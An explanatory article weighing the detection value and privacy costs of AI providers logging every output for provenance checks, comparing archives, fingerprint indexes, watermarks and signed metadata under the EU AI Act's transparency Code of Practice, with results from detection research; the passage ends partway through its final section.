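# Logging every AI output to prove where content came from: detection value, privacy costs and alternatives

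## What a record of AI outputs would contain, and what it is for

An AI provider, meaning a company that runs a system such as ChatGPT or Claude, can keep a copy of everything its system generates because every answer passes through its servers. Engineers call this logging. If somebody later wants to know the provenance of a text or picture, meaning where it came from, the provider can search the copies for a match, which is called retrieval-based detection. This is one of several ways to recognise AI content, and it raises privacy concerns because the copies record what the system wrote for millions of people, often on private matters.

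A teacher who suspects that ChatGPT wrote a student's 600-word essay might ask OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, whether it did. An editor with an unsolicited article might ask the same thing, as might a shopping site with 400 oddly fluent reviews. In December 2026 the teacher would get no answer, because OpenAI's public checking tool accepts images, audio and PDFs, and its text detector is open only to research institutions and similar bodies that apply for access.

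Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as artificial. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026, with a deadline of 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market. The article prescribes no technique, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) leaves logging optional.

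Any method of identifying AI-generated content can miss AI-generated items or wrongly flag human-made ones. The detection rate is the share of AI-generated items that the method correctly flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human-made items that it wrongly flags. If a school runs 1,000 essays that students wrote themselves through a detector with a 1% false positive rate, about ten students will face a false accusation.

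How bad that is depends on how much cheating there is. If there are also 100 AI-written essays and the detector catches 60% of them, the school gets 60 correct flags alongside the ten wrong ones, so one flag in seven is wrong. With only 20 AI-written essays, it gets 12 correct flags, and nearly half of all flags are wrong. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, held every detector in their main tests to a 1% false positive rate and acknowledged that even this was probably too high for real use. Loosening any detector's threshold catches more AI text but also leads to more false accusations, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate.

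### Four ways to answer the teacher

Signed metadata is a note about origin that the provider attaches to a file and seals with a digital signature. The usual format is Content Credentials, from the industry coalition C2PA. It records which tool made the file and when, and it includes a hash, a short code computed from the content, so that an altered file no longer matches its note. A forger would need the provider's private key, but a screenshot or a file conversion is enough to remove the note, and plain text from a chat window has nowhere to store one.

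A watermark is a pattern in the content itself. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about the weather on a cold day, where the next word could just as well be "overcast" as "grey". Normally a random number determines the choice. A watermarking system instead uses a secret key and the few preceding words, and a detector with the same key later checks whether the words of a passage match the key more often than would happen by chance. The method needs long passages with many possible word choices, so it does poorly on short answers, bare facts and code, and thorough rewriting or translation can remove the pattern. OpenAI reports detection rates for its own text watermark from 42.2% in Romanian to 69.0% in Spanish at a 1% false positive rate, and adds that it can strengthen the mark in languages where the signal is weak. An attacker can also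 change a few words of watermarked text to make it libellous, and the surviving mark then falsely attributes the libel to the provider. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, finds that marks tough enough to survive heavy editing are open to this kind of forgery.

A classifier is a program trained on large sets of human and AI writing to tell the two apart by style. It needs only the finished text, so the teacher can use one today without OpenAI's help. It is less accurate on paraphrased text and unfamiliar subjects. In the 2023 tests by Krishna and colleagues, OpenAI's own classifier caught 30.0% of passages from GPT-3.5, then a leading model, and 15.6% after a second model had thoroughly reworded them. OpenAI withdrew the classifier that July because of its low accuracy. Puccetti still finds both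 weaknesses in commercial services such as GPTZero and Pangram.

The remaining method is to search stored outputs. The provider saves each output as its system produces it, compares a candidate text with everything in the store, and reports a match if the closest result passes a set threshold. Krishna and colleagues proposed this as a remedy for paraphrasing, since a reworded essay keeps its meaning and a search by meaning can still find the original. The search finds only what is in the store, so it misses text from other companies' systems, text the provider generated before it began logging or has since deleted, and text people generate on their own machines with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Very short passages are also hard to identify because they resemble too many other texts.

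Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, group watermarks and stored-output search together as "prepared" methods, which work only if the provider acted before the text left its servers. The case for preparing rests partly on a limit to what anyone can learn from style. Their survey restates a bound that Sadasivan and colleagues derived in 2023 for detectors that work from the finished text alone:

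AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the model's writing differs statistically from people's. At TV = 0.2 the best possible detector reaches an AUROC of 0.68, and this limit falls towards 0.5 as models come to write more like people. Chakraborty and colleagues replied that more text from the same source makes detection possible again, with the number of samples needed growing roughly as 1/TV². This helps a platform that can watch an account for months more than a teacher with one essay. Krishna and colleagues point out that searching stored outputs avoids this problem, because it compares one text with another and doesn't depend on how human the prose sounds.

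### What one entry holds

A useful log entry can range from a code computed from one output to a full transcript with a name on it. A provider can choose from five fields: the output, the prompt that led to it, the account that sent the prompt, the time, and a fingerprint, which is a short code that allows matching without the readable text. Puccetti describes a fuller log, a large database of texts saved with the time of generation and a user ID. Krishna and colleagues' search uses only the outputs, either as words or as embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text).

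A log can omit prompts, because a provenance check, which tests whether a given item matches something the system generated, doesn't need them. This keeps out some private material, such as a medical letter someone wants explained or a contract they want summarised, but the protection is limited because outputs can repeat what was in the prompt. If a tenant pastes in a letter to her landlord and asks for grammar corrections, the output is her letter with minor changes, so a log of outputs alone still contains the letter.

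A check of her letter would also be misleading, because it would find an almost perfect match even though she wrote the letter. By contrast, Anthropic explains that when Claude only proofreads, nearly all the words remain the person's, so a watermark has little or nothing to attach to. Article 50(2) exempts systems to the extent that they assist with standard editing, although Puccetti found no definition of such assistance. A provider with a log would have to either filter out these outputs, deciding case by case how much correction amounts to authorship, or tell the teacher that a match means only that the system once produced this text.

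### Which system, and which user

To check whether its system made something, a provider needs only the output or its fingerprint. Identifying the user who made it requires different entries. A sample result for an image in OpenAI's developer documentation gives the issuer, the model and the time of generation to the second, with no field for the user. That result comes from signed metadata, but a log could return the same details. OpenAI and Anthropic both state that their marks contain no information about the person, the organisation or the prompt.

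To identify the user who generated an output, the provider needs a link from that output to an account. This is a reverse search, which starts from content and looks for the person, whereas an ordinary request starts from a person and asks for the content. The output itself can also carry the link. Puccetti cites work on multi-bit watermarks, which hide a message in the wording that is long enough to encode user information, so a provider could identify the user from the text and confirm the result in its log.

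The teacher doesn't need the account field, because the student's name is on the essay. A match alone is enough to start a disciplinary case, so even an answer without names can have serious consequences for one person. The account would be useful to the shopping site, because four hundred reviews from apparently separate customers would look very different if a single account had generated them all. Police investigating an anonymous threat would want the account most of all.

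A log doesn't need the account field to show whether content is synthetic. Omitting the field protects users less than it seems to, though, because anyone with access to the provider's other records, such as saved chat histories, could match them to an entry's text and exact time and identify the user. Rounding the time to the nearest day would help a little, but the text alone will often be enough to find the conversation. A provider that wants its log to show only whether its system produced the content therefore has to consider all the other records it keeps.

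### Whose privacy is at stake

A log of AI outputs most obviously affects users, because it holds the advice they sought and the letters they had a machine draft. If it includes the account field, it stores these under their names.

Outputs may also name people who have never used the system, such as an employee in a draft dismissal letter or a patient in a summary of a doctor's notes. These people have no account to check and probably do not know that the log entry exists. Removing the account field does not protect them, because their names are in the text itself.

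Submitting content for checking also carries privacy risks. A teacher may hand over a student's work, and a reporter who wants to know whether a leaked memo is fabricated may reveal it to the provider. OpenAI says it examines submitted files only for its own marks and does not store them unless the law requires it. Searching a provider's private log requires sending the provider the content, or at least something computed from it. Signed metadata avoids this because anyone can read it with a compatible tool on their own computer.

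People who query the log can use it to invade someone else's privacy. Krishna and colleagues list this among the limits of their method, since strangers can get a yes-or-no answer on whether a text matches any response the system has ever given. Someone who suspects that a colleague drafted a complaint with ChatGPT could write several likely versions and submit them one after another. A looser matching threshold makes this easier, because a search that catches paraphrases will also accept approximate guesses. A provider can cap the number of queries or restrict who may ask, but a strict enough restriction leaves the teacher unable to check the log, as she is now.

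## The three positions: store the outputs, store only fingerprints, or store nothing

Any log that can answer the teacher's question also holds material that users and third parties would rather keep private. A provider can accept this, keep every output in readable form (an output archive) and control who may search it. It can instead keep a fingerprint index, which holds only short codes computed from the outputs, or keep no record and rely on signed metadata and watermarks. The first draft of the EU's Code of Practice included a duty to log or fingerprint outputs "where necessary", but the final version, six months later, made this optional.

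### Store the outputs

The Brookings policy report *Detecting AI fingerprints* lists searching a store of past outputs as one of the four most prominent approaches to detection. Krishna and colleagues tested the idea in 2023 and argue for it on technical, practical and legal grounds.

The technical case for storing outputs is that a search ignores style, so the "quality of generated text is irrelevant to our detector's accuracy". That is right, but the search has its own sources of error. As the archive grows, it becomes more likely to contain something that resembles a text a person wrote. Models also reproduce existing texts, so if one user asks for the Gettysburg Address, the archive will contain Lincoln's speech and will match anybody who quotes it. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the provider also search its training data and discount any passage found in both, which means running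 a second search over the whole training set.

They point out that major providers store outputs anyway. In 2023 OpenAI kept ChatGPT conversations for about a month to monitor abuse, even for users who had turned off their history. The paper estimates that ChatGPT produced a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a month, based on 2 billion visits at 500 tokens each. That much text would fill 5 terabytes, roughly one portable hard disk. Usage has grown since then, but even a hundred times as much text would be only half a percent of the 100,000 terabytes the paper gives for Google's search index.

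Logging outputs raises privacy concerns even though storage is cheap. A record that outsiders can query exposes people more than one that a few abuse reviewers can open for a month. Krishna and colleagues would therefore limit the service to trusted people who agree not to misuse it, such as college teachers, and return only a yes or no. They would also have providers encourage users to leave sensitive details out of their prompts, but someone asking about a diagnosis or being fired can't do that.

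Krishna and colleagues think an archive could give the provider "a reliable method to prove innocence" if someone sues over a malicious text and blames the provider's system. But a claim may arrive a year after the text appeared, and an archive that deletes outputs after 30 days would no longer hold the relevant records.

A failed search is also weaker evidence if somebody may have reworded the text. In the harder of Krishna and colleagues' two large tests, the search found about 80% of paraphrased passages at a 1% false positive rate. If a court initially thought it equally likely that the system did or did not write the text, a failed search would still leave about a one-in-six chance that it did. For a long, unaltered text, a complete archive would nearly settle the matter, provided the court trusted the defendant's word that nothing was missing. Long storage also conflicts with users'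 right to have their data deleted, though the researchers believe detection can temporarily override that right.

### Store only fingerprints

In *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images*, Singhi, Yadav and colleagues (2025) propose a registry that can be searched without storing readable outputs. They also distrust watermarks and signed metadata, because everyday edits such as compression and filters damage both. Their registry would hold a perceptual hash of each generated image, a short code that stays nearly the same when someone crops or recolours the picture.

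They think storing hashes instead of images is not enough, because someone who obtained the hash of a generated image might reconstruct part of the prompt and learn something about the person who typed it. They therefore encrypt the hashes too, and hold that "even the data owner should not be able to reconstruct the query database". In their design, several organisations, such as the provider and a regulator, each hold part of the key. No single organisation can read the index, and a search shows only whether the index contains a close match.

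This is the position's main attraction, because the protection doesn't depend on one company behaving well. A thief who copied the index would get unreadable data, and so would police who served an order on the provider alone. However, the provider's servers still create each image in readable form. If the provider also keeps users' image histories, the thief and the police can get the images from those, so the index protects people only once the provider has deleted its other copies. Singhi and colleagues cite a 30-day retention limit for DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, with exceptions for anonymised data and for legal or security needs.

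The design also lets the parties store an encrypted copy of each image, which they can open together under agreed conditions to support later copyright claims. This option weakens the position further, because it would create an archive of outputs that anyone who could persuade or compel enough of the keyholders could read.

Singhi and colleagues acknowledge that their index needs a code for each image, while a watermark needs only one for each creator. They also doubt that their design suits large-scale use, because searching encrypted codes is so slow. They worked only on images. Text poses a different problem, because a paraphrase can replace most of the words and keep the meaning.

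### Store nothing

Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher, devised a watermark for text during a year at OpenAI, when he also gave the talk published as *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022). His August 2026 blog post, *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, recounts how he devised it. It was the forerunner of the watermark that Claude now carries. One secret key can serve many conversations, so the provider doesn't have to keep a record of any of them.

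Some people suggested that OpenAI could keep every output and look texts up. According to Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, Aaronson agreed that it could but said this would raise a privacy issue, and he mentioned a possible exception for law enforcement without elaborating. Even an exception for rare cases would require the provider to store everyone's outputs, because nobody knows in advance which ones will matter to a criminal inquiry.

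One argument for storing nothing is that data a provider never kept cannot leak or be handed over under a court order. Access controls and deletion schedules protect stored data only as long as the provider, its staff and its future owners respect them.

This position gives up detection. Aaronson notes that translating or paraphrasing text can remove a watermark, and that an even simpler way is to ask the model to put emojis between the words and then delete them. He also cites a theoretical result suggesting that no watermark for language models will ever be completely foolproof. Stored outputs help most with paraphrased text, where the watermark fails.

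Watermarks also work only if providers adopt them, and that took four years. OpenAI's leadership rejected Aaronson's scheme, mostly because they feared customers would switch to a rival without a watermark. Google watermarked its Gemini models' text in a similar way but tightly restricted who could check for the watermark, so it was of limited use to the academics who had been begging Aaronson for a way to catch cheating. Aaronson credits EU regulation for the change in 2026, when Anthropic began to watermark Claude's text and OpenAI suggested that it would follow.

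A watermark can itself carry user information, so keeping no records protects users' identities only if the provider also leaves that information out of the watermark. One of Aaronson's readers predicted that companies would eventually add user IDs if the watermark had room for them.

Another reader, Tim McCormack, asked why Anthropic didn't use fingerprints instead. His scheme would split each text into chunks, store only a hash of each chunk, and let anyone check whether a given hash is in the store. He thought this could preserve confidentiality even if the provider published all the hashes. But an ordinary hash changes completely if the input changes at all, so rewording something in every chunk would defeat the search. Publishing the hashes would also let anyone test unlimited guesses at other people's texts.

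Danylo Yakymenko, a third reader, asked what would stop Anthropic from hashing somebody else's text and adding it to the database. The objection applies to every kind of log, because an entry proves only that the provider added it, unless an outsider can verify when and how. A watermark is safer in this respect because the provider can't make an existing human text carry its mark without changing the words.

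### From a duty to an option in the EU Code

The Code of Practice is a voluntary document, written by independent experts, that AI companies can sign to show how they comply with Article 50(2) of the AI Act. *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, December 2025) proposed that signatories "will establish and maintain" fingerprinting or logging "where necessary to address deficiencies" in metadata and watermarks. It gave direct logging for text and perceptual hashing for visual content as examples. Its glossary defined logging as "verbatim recording and indexing", so logging text would mean keeping a readable archive.

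Chatbot companies would have found the condition hard to avoid, because few could have claimed that their marks had no deficiencies on short answers. Companies that supply models to others might have avoided logging, because the draft presented forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI generation in unmarked content, as an alternative. The logging provision itself, sub-measure 1.1.3, included no privacy safeguards.

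By March 2026 the duty to log was gone. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) explained in *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that they had made voluntary the elements of the first draft that went beyond the AI Act's obligations. They did not name the logging provision, but it fits the description, because a log can help with the detection that Article 50(2) requires but does not mark the content. The European Commission's final text of June 2026 kept logging as an option.

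| | First draft, December 2025 | Second draft, March 2026 | Final text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Required "where necessary" | Optional supplement | Optional supplement, insufficient alone |
| Grounds for logging | Deficiencies in the marks | Deficiencies in the marks, weighed against privacy, security, scale and cost | Same weighing, but no deficiency needed |
| Data covered | AI-generated or manipulated content | Output data only | Output data only |
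| User control | None | Over what the provider logs, how it stores the data and for how long | Same, plus how the data is accessed |
| Deletion | No rule | Secure deletion once the log has served its purpose | Limited retention periods, then secure and immediate deletion |
| Prompts | No rule | No general commitment to log, monitor or retain them | Same |
| Content people submit for checking | No rule | No verbatim copy, but fingerprinting or logging still possible | Deletion immediately after the check |

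The Code keeps all the second draft's safeguards for the log, including respect for media freedom and the protection of journalists' sources. It uses "may" for free choices and "will" for commitments that signatories must meet. Signatories can therefore choose whether to log, but those that do must limit the log to outputs and give users control.

The rules for people who submit content changed more. Under the second draft, if a reporter submitted a leaked memo for checking, the provider could have kept a fingerprint of it. The final text requires the provider to delete the memo at once and to keep at most minimal data, such as traffic logs, for security. It also encourages providers, where technically feasible, to ask only for a derivative of the content that, like a fingerprint, does not reveal its meaning.

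User control can weaken detection. A student who plans to hand in ChatGPT's essay has good reason to turn logging off or choose the shortest retention period, and if users have that much control, the log will mostly catch people who never thought to change the settings. Krishna and colleagues would let detection temporarily override a user's request for deletion, whereas the Code gives users a say from the start. The Code does not specify how much control they must have, so a signatory could try to offer less than the option to turn logging off.

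For plain text, the final Code comes closest to the position that marks are enough. A watermark alone meets its marking requirement for text in a chat window or on a web page, but a log alone never does. Text shorter than 200 tokens, about 150 words in English, needs no watermark. Krishna and colleagues' search was already near its best at 50 tokens. The shopping site's 400 suspicious reviews, at perhaps 80 words each, would fall between those two lengths, so a log might help where the Code requires no watermark. But short texts resemble one another, and a store as large as ChatGPT's would produce more accidental matches than the 2 million entries used in that search.

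The first draft would have required providers to offer a signed certificate with a piece of text, which the user could show to others as proof that an AI system had produced it. The second draft only encouraged this, and the final text omits it. With certificates, the user keeps the record and the provider doesn't need an archive, but they help only when people are willing to admit to using AI, which a student hiding it from a teacher is not.

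### Who has signed

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed at least one of the Code's two sections, and 103 of them had signed the section for providers (European Commission, 2026). The provider signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, the image company Black Forest Labs, the video company Synthesia, and some companies that make marking and detection tools. The chatbot developers xAI and DeepSeek and the image generator Midjourney are not on the list.

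The list shows which section each organisation signed but not its optional choices, so it can't be used to tell whether any signatory logs outputs for provenance checks. OpenAI says its public checking tool looks only for the company's own marks, so the tool does not appear to search a log. A signatory that does use the logging option must give its users access to the logging policy, so they should be able to find out about the practice.

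### Where the positions part

An archive is worth having only if it catches enough that a watermark misses. It will add little if most students submit AI-written essays unchanged, because the watermark will find the longer ones. If most students run the essays through a second model first, stored outputs may be the only good evidence left. Supporters of an archive also need data protection law to allow long storage for this purpose, even when some users object, because the log loses much of its value if guilty users can have their records deleted.

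The added risk from leaks and compelled access depends on what providers already keep. Krishna and colleagues treat the month of conversations that providers already store as a reason to build the search. Someone who shares Aaronson's worry could answer that provenance checks would give providers a reason to keep conversations longer, and that each extra month adds to what a thief can steal or a court can order the company to produce. How often such thefts and court orders have happened matters more to this argument than any general view about privacy.

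A fingerprint index would remove much of the disagreement if it could detect outputs without revealing their content. A perceptual hash might do this for images. A text fingerprint that survives paraphrasing has to represent the text's meaning, so it may reveal some of that meaning. Encryption could hide the fingerprints, but it is practical only if a provider can search billions of them at a tolerable cost, and Singhi and colleagues doubt that their own version allows this.

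Open-weight models make all of these arrangements less effective at detection, because a student who runs one at home leaves no record with the provider and can switch off a watermark that the software adds as it generates text. As more people do this, a provider detects less by recording everyone else.

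## How much detection a stored archive adds

Most of the evidence on how much AI text an output archive catches comes from the search that Krishna and colleagues built in 2023 for models now several generations old. Other researchers have since attacked the search with repeated paraphrasing and with mixtures of human and AI text. The effect of archive size is harder for outside researchers to test. Krishna and colleagues' largest archive held 15 million outputs, and they estimated that collecting a billion from ChatGPT would have cost them about $1 million.

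### How the search works

The provider converts every answer its model gives into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the content, and stores it. When a teacher submits an essay, the same program converts the essay into a vector. The search compares that vector with every stored one and keeps the highest similarity:

score = max over all i of (y′ · yᵢ) / (|y′| |yᵢ|)

Here y′ is the essay's vector and yᵢ is the vector of the i-th stored answer. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have nothing in common. If the score exceeds a threshold T, the provider tells the teacher that its system produced the essay. A paraphrase scores lower than an unaltered copy, which scores 1, so the provider has to lower T to catch heavier paraphrases.

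T has to be set by testing. Krishna and colleagues ran human-written answers to the same questions through the search and set T so that 1% of them scored above it. A provider would have to do the same with its own store, and again as the store grew.

The researchers measured similarity in two ways. The first, an embedding search, uses a model trained on pairs of paraphrases, so texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The average score was 0.76 for two translations of the same paragraph of a novel and 0.09 for random paragraphs from the same book. The second, BM25, is a formula from the 1990s that search engines use to rank pages by shared words. It gives more weight to words that are rare in the store, so "photosynthesis" counts for more than "because". BM25 finds the closest stored answer, which is then scored as twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words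 in both texts. If a 300-word essay shares 180 words with a 300-word answer, the score is 360/600, or 0.6.

Word-overlap search with BM25 caught paraphrases better than embedding search in most of the tests. This is probably because a paraphraser can change verbs and sentence order but has to keep names, numbers and technical terms, which BM25 weights most heavily. But if a student translates ChatGPT's English answer into Portuguese, the two texts share almost no words, and only an embedding search that works across languages has a chance of matching them.

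### The 2023 results

In the main test, GPT-2 XL, OPT-13B and GPT-3.5 answered 3,000 "how" and "why" questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, with answers of about 300 tokens. Krishna and colleagues then rewrote the answers with DIPPER, a paraphrasing model they had trained on pairs of English translations of the same foreign novels. At its heaviest setting, DIPPER changed around 60% of the words and reordered the content. The table shows the percentage of these paraphrases that each method caught at a 1% false positive rate.

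| Method | GPT-2 XL | OPT-13B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive search, BM25 | 97.8 | 97.3 | 96.2 |
| Archive search, embeddings | 87.7 | 85.3 | 85.1 |
| Watermark | 55.8 | 51.4 | not tested |
| OpenAI's classifier | 32.7 | 21.6 | 38.1 |

Before paraphrasing, the archive search and the watermark both caught every answer, so the archive's advantage in this test came entirely from rewritten text.

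Detection was much worse for one model in a test in the paper's appendix, where the models continued Wikipedia passages after reading two sentences. BM25 caught 98.0% of the heaviest paraphrases of GPT-2 XL's text but only 37.4% of GPT-3.5's. When Krishna and colleagues pooled the three models' outputs in one store, the rate for GPT-2 XL fell to 78.7%, while the rate for GPT-3.5 stayed at 37.4%. Plausibly, GPT-3.5 had learned Wikipedia well enough to continue the articles much as their human editors had. The human passages would then have scored high against GPT-3.5's stored text, which would have raised the threshold for a 1% false positive rate and let more paraphrases through. If that is right, an archive becomes less accurate on factual subjects as models improve, even though the search doesn't depend on writing style.

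The test of scale used 2,000 paraphrases to search two stores of text from a single model, one in the style of Project Gutenberg's old books and one in the style of Wikipedia. As each store grew from 1 million to 15 million outputs, the detection rate fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for the book-style text and from 90.0% to 80.4% for the Wikipedia-style text.

The length of the submitted text mattered more than the size of the archive. With a store of 2 million outputs, BM25 caught fewer than 25% of paraphrases when the submitted text was only 20 tokens long, and the detection rate levelled off from about 50 tokens.

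### Repeated rewriting

Repeated paraphrasing makes a text harder to find in an archive. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) stored 1,000 passages from a small model and rewrote them up to five times with DIPPER, a paraphrasing model. The archive search still caught nearly all of them after one rewrite, but fewer than about 60% after five. Watermark detection dropped further, to fewer than 20% of passages after five rewrites.

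Ghosal and colleagues report a steeper fall for archive searches, 75% after five rewrites, and ask whether the rewritten text still had its original meaning. If it didn't, the search was right to find no match. Sadasivan and colleagues' own checks suggest that most of the meaning survived. Human raters gave one of the top two marks for preserving the content to 70% of passages after one rewrite and 61% after five. A question-answering model got 95.5% of its answers right using rewritten passages, compared with 97% using the originals. A student might have to repair a few sentences, but would still have a usable essay.

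The archive search also works on text from newer models. *SEFD* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2024) stored four models' answers to 1,300 questions and paraphrased them with DIPPER. The newest model was GPT-4o mini. For each model, the paraphrases scored clearly higher than human answers to the same questions.

These tests are weak evidence about a student in 2026, who can ask a far more capable model to keep the argument but change the examples and structure. The rewritten essay might share so little with the stored answer that no safe threshold would catch it. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (2026), a paper on AI-text detection, still lists searching stored outputs among the effective defences against paraphrasing, but it relies on earlier research.

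### AI passages inside human writing

Many essays are partly AI-written. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) tested this case by pasting AI passages into human documents so that only 25% or 10% of the text came from the model. The watermark detected both mixtures better than the archive search did, although the archive search had equalled or beaten it on machine paraphrases.

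The difference comes from how each method adds up evidence. Their watermark divides the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" half after each word and nudges the model towards green words. The detector counts the green tokens g among all n tokens and computes

z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

Human text has a z close to 0, and a common cut-off for a positive result is 4. Suppose a quarter of a document comes from the model, and 85% of that part is green, compared with half of the human part. At 200 tokens z is about 2.5, below the cut-off. At 800 tokens it is almost 5, so the same share of AI text is easier to detect in a longer document.

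Word overlap does not grow in this way. If a student copies a 300-word answer into a 3,000-word essay, the two texts share 300 of their combined 3,300 words, ignoring the ordinary words that any two English texts share. The score is twice 300 divided by 3,300, or 0.18. Adding more human writing lowers it.

The provider could instead cut the essay into passages and search for each one. In Krishna and colleagues' tests, half of an unaltered answer matched 86.2% of the time, and text joined from halves of two different answers matched 94.7% of the time. After paraphrasing, the rate for joined text fell to 56.1%. Searching for each passage separately also makes a false match more likely. If each of 20 passages has a 1% chance of matching by accident, and the chances are independent, an entirely human essay has an 18% chance of at least one match. To offset this, the provider would have to raise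 the threshold and would then miss more paraphrases.

### The size of a present-day archive

Krishna and colleagues estimate that a trillion tokens take up 5 terabytes, or 5 bytes per token. At 500 tokens an answer, a billion answers take up 2.5 terabytes. A provider that generates three billion answers a day, a reasonable working figure for the largest services in 2026, would hold about 225 terabytes after 30 days and 2.7 petabytes after a year. Storing an embedding of each answer would roughly double this, because 768 numbers of 4 bytes each take up about 3 kilobytes, slightly more than the answer itself. With embeddings, the one-year archive would still be only about 6% of the size that Krishna and colleagues give for Google's search index.

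Searching the archive is also practical. Krishna and colleagues searched 15 million outputs in one second on a laptop-class processor. At that speed, searching thirty days of answers at three billion a day, or 90 billion entries, would take the same processor 100 minutes, or a thousand such processors six seconds. A teacher could also limit the search to the two weeks between setting the essay and collecting it, which Krishna and colleagues suggest to reduce both the computation and the number of irrelevant entries.

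Accuracy is the main problem, because 90 billion entries are 6,000 times as many as the largest published test of this search covered. In the Wikipedia test, the detection rate fell by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the store. If that continued, a 30-day archive would catch about half of the heavily paraphrased passages on encyclopedic subjects. The same extrapolation for the book-style text gives about 94%. Both figures extend a trend far beyond the short range it was measured over, but the gap between them suggests that subject matter would affect detection more than archive size alone.

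Some evidence suggests that the trend would get worse. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) embedded about 190 million web documents and measured how similar each one was to its closest neighbour as the collection grew. If the embeddings were spread evenly in all directions, the average gap between a document and its closest neighbour would be proportional to N^(−2/d), where N is the number of documents and d is the number of values in each embedding. With 128 values, a collection a thousand times larger would have gaps only about 10% smaller. Real documents followed a simple law of this kind up to about a million, but beyond 10 million the gaps shrank much faster than it predicted. In a collection of 44 million AI-written documents, this departure came at about a tenth of the size it did for web documents.

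Kazdan and colleagues studied training data and did not test detection. But if every text has a closer neighbour in a larger store, so does an honest student's essay, and the provider must either accept more false accusations or raise its threshold for a match. The main collection they used had also had duplicates removed, whereas an archive would contain thousands of answers to the same homework question.

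Krishna and colleagues give reasons for more optimism. Long texts have more room to differ, so two essays on the same subject are rarely similar throughout. BM25 compares specific words as well as subject, whereas Kazdan and colleagues measured only embeddings. Unaltered AI text should match its own entry perfectly in an archive of any size, so growth mainly makes paraphrases harder to detect.

### False positives that come from the archive itself

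Models repeat existing human text even in response to ordinary requests. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) asked chatbots for things like letters and tutorials, then searched the public web for matching text. Between 8% and 15% of the output fell within strings of at least 50 characters that already existed online. For encyclopedia-style requests, the figure was over 27%.

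Most of these strings are too short to matter in a search that compares whole passages. About 2.5% of outputs contained a copied string of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. But at three billion answers a day, 0.01% is 300,000 answers, each with a copied passage of perhaps 170 words. The original passage, or a legitimate quotation of it, could then match the archive and be mistaken for AI output unless the provider also searched its training data. Aerni and colleagues used 10 terabytes of web text as a stand-in for the models' training data.

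#### Common answers to common questions

If ten thousand students ask ChatGPT why the First World War began, the archive will hold ten thousand essays about alliances, the naval race and Sarajevo. A student who writes her own essay will cover the same topics. The search compares her essay with all of them and reports the closest, so each extra answer in the archive adds another chance of a false match. Krishna and colleagues did not account for this in their threshold, because their stores held one answer to each question, or three when they pooled the models.

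Chatbots often give similar answers when asked the same thing repeatedly. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8, while unrelated answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models' answers to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, so a Gemini essay could match an entry in ChatGPT's archive. A teacher would then be correctly told that the essay looked AI-written but given the wrong company's name.

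Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute how much these scores mean. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request also scored above 0.8. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question. This interpretation is more worrying for an archive, because an honest student's answer may also score high against stored answers to that question.

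The false positive rate depends on how close human answers come to the models' answers, which neither group measured. A comparison of the two by He and colleagues found that human answers scored well below paraphrases, but their store held only one answer to each question from each model. Krishna and colleagues point out that the search looks for one close match. Ten thousand essays may together contain everything the student says without any one essay resembling hers throughout. Only a provider could test this on a real archive, by searching it for matches to essays that students wrote before chatbots existed.

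Short texts are more prone to false matches. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. Anyone who wrote that time is a river without using AI would still have a near match in the archive.

#### Human text that somebody fed to the model

Sadasivan and colleagues describe how a teacher could frame a student for using ChatGPT. The teacher asks ChatGPT to paraphrase the student's essay, and the provider logs the paraphrase. When the teacher then submits the original essay for checking, the search finds a close match. The attack worked every time in their tests, even though the attacker could not see the logged outputs. Faking a watermark took far more effort because they had to query the model a million times to learn the watermark's pattern.

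As with the tenant's letter, the same match can arise innocently when a student asks a chatbot to polish her own draft.

The timestamp would expose the teacher, because the paraphrase would be logged after the student submitted the essay. This works only if the provider reports the time and the school can show when it received the essay. The timestamp would not protect a student whose classmate had pasted in an early draft. A log of prompts would settle both cases by showing that the essay went into the system before the paraphrase came out. But the EU Code protects users' privacy by limiting optional logs to outputs, so they would lack the evidence that could clear an accused student.

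### How much AI content a search would catch

The share of AI content that an archive catches depends on coverage and retention as well as on the match rate:

share caught = share made by logging providers × share still retained × match rate

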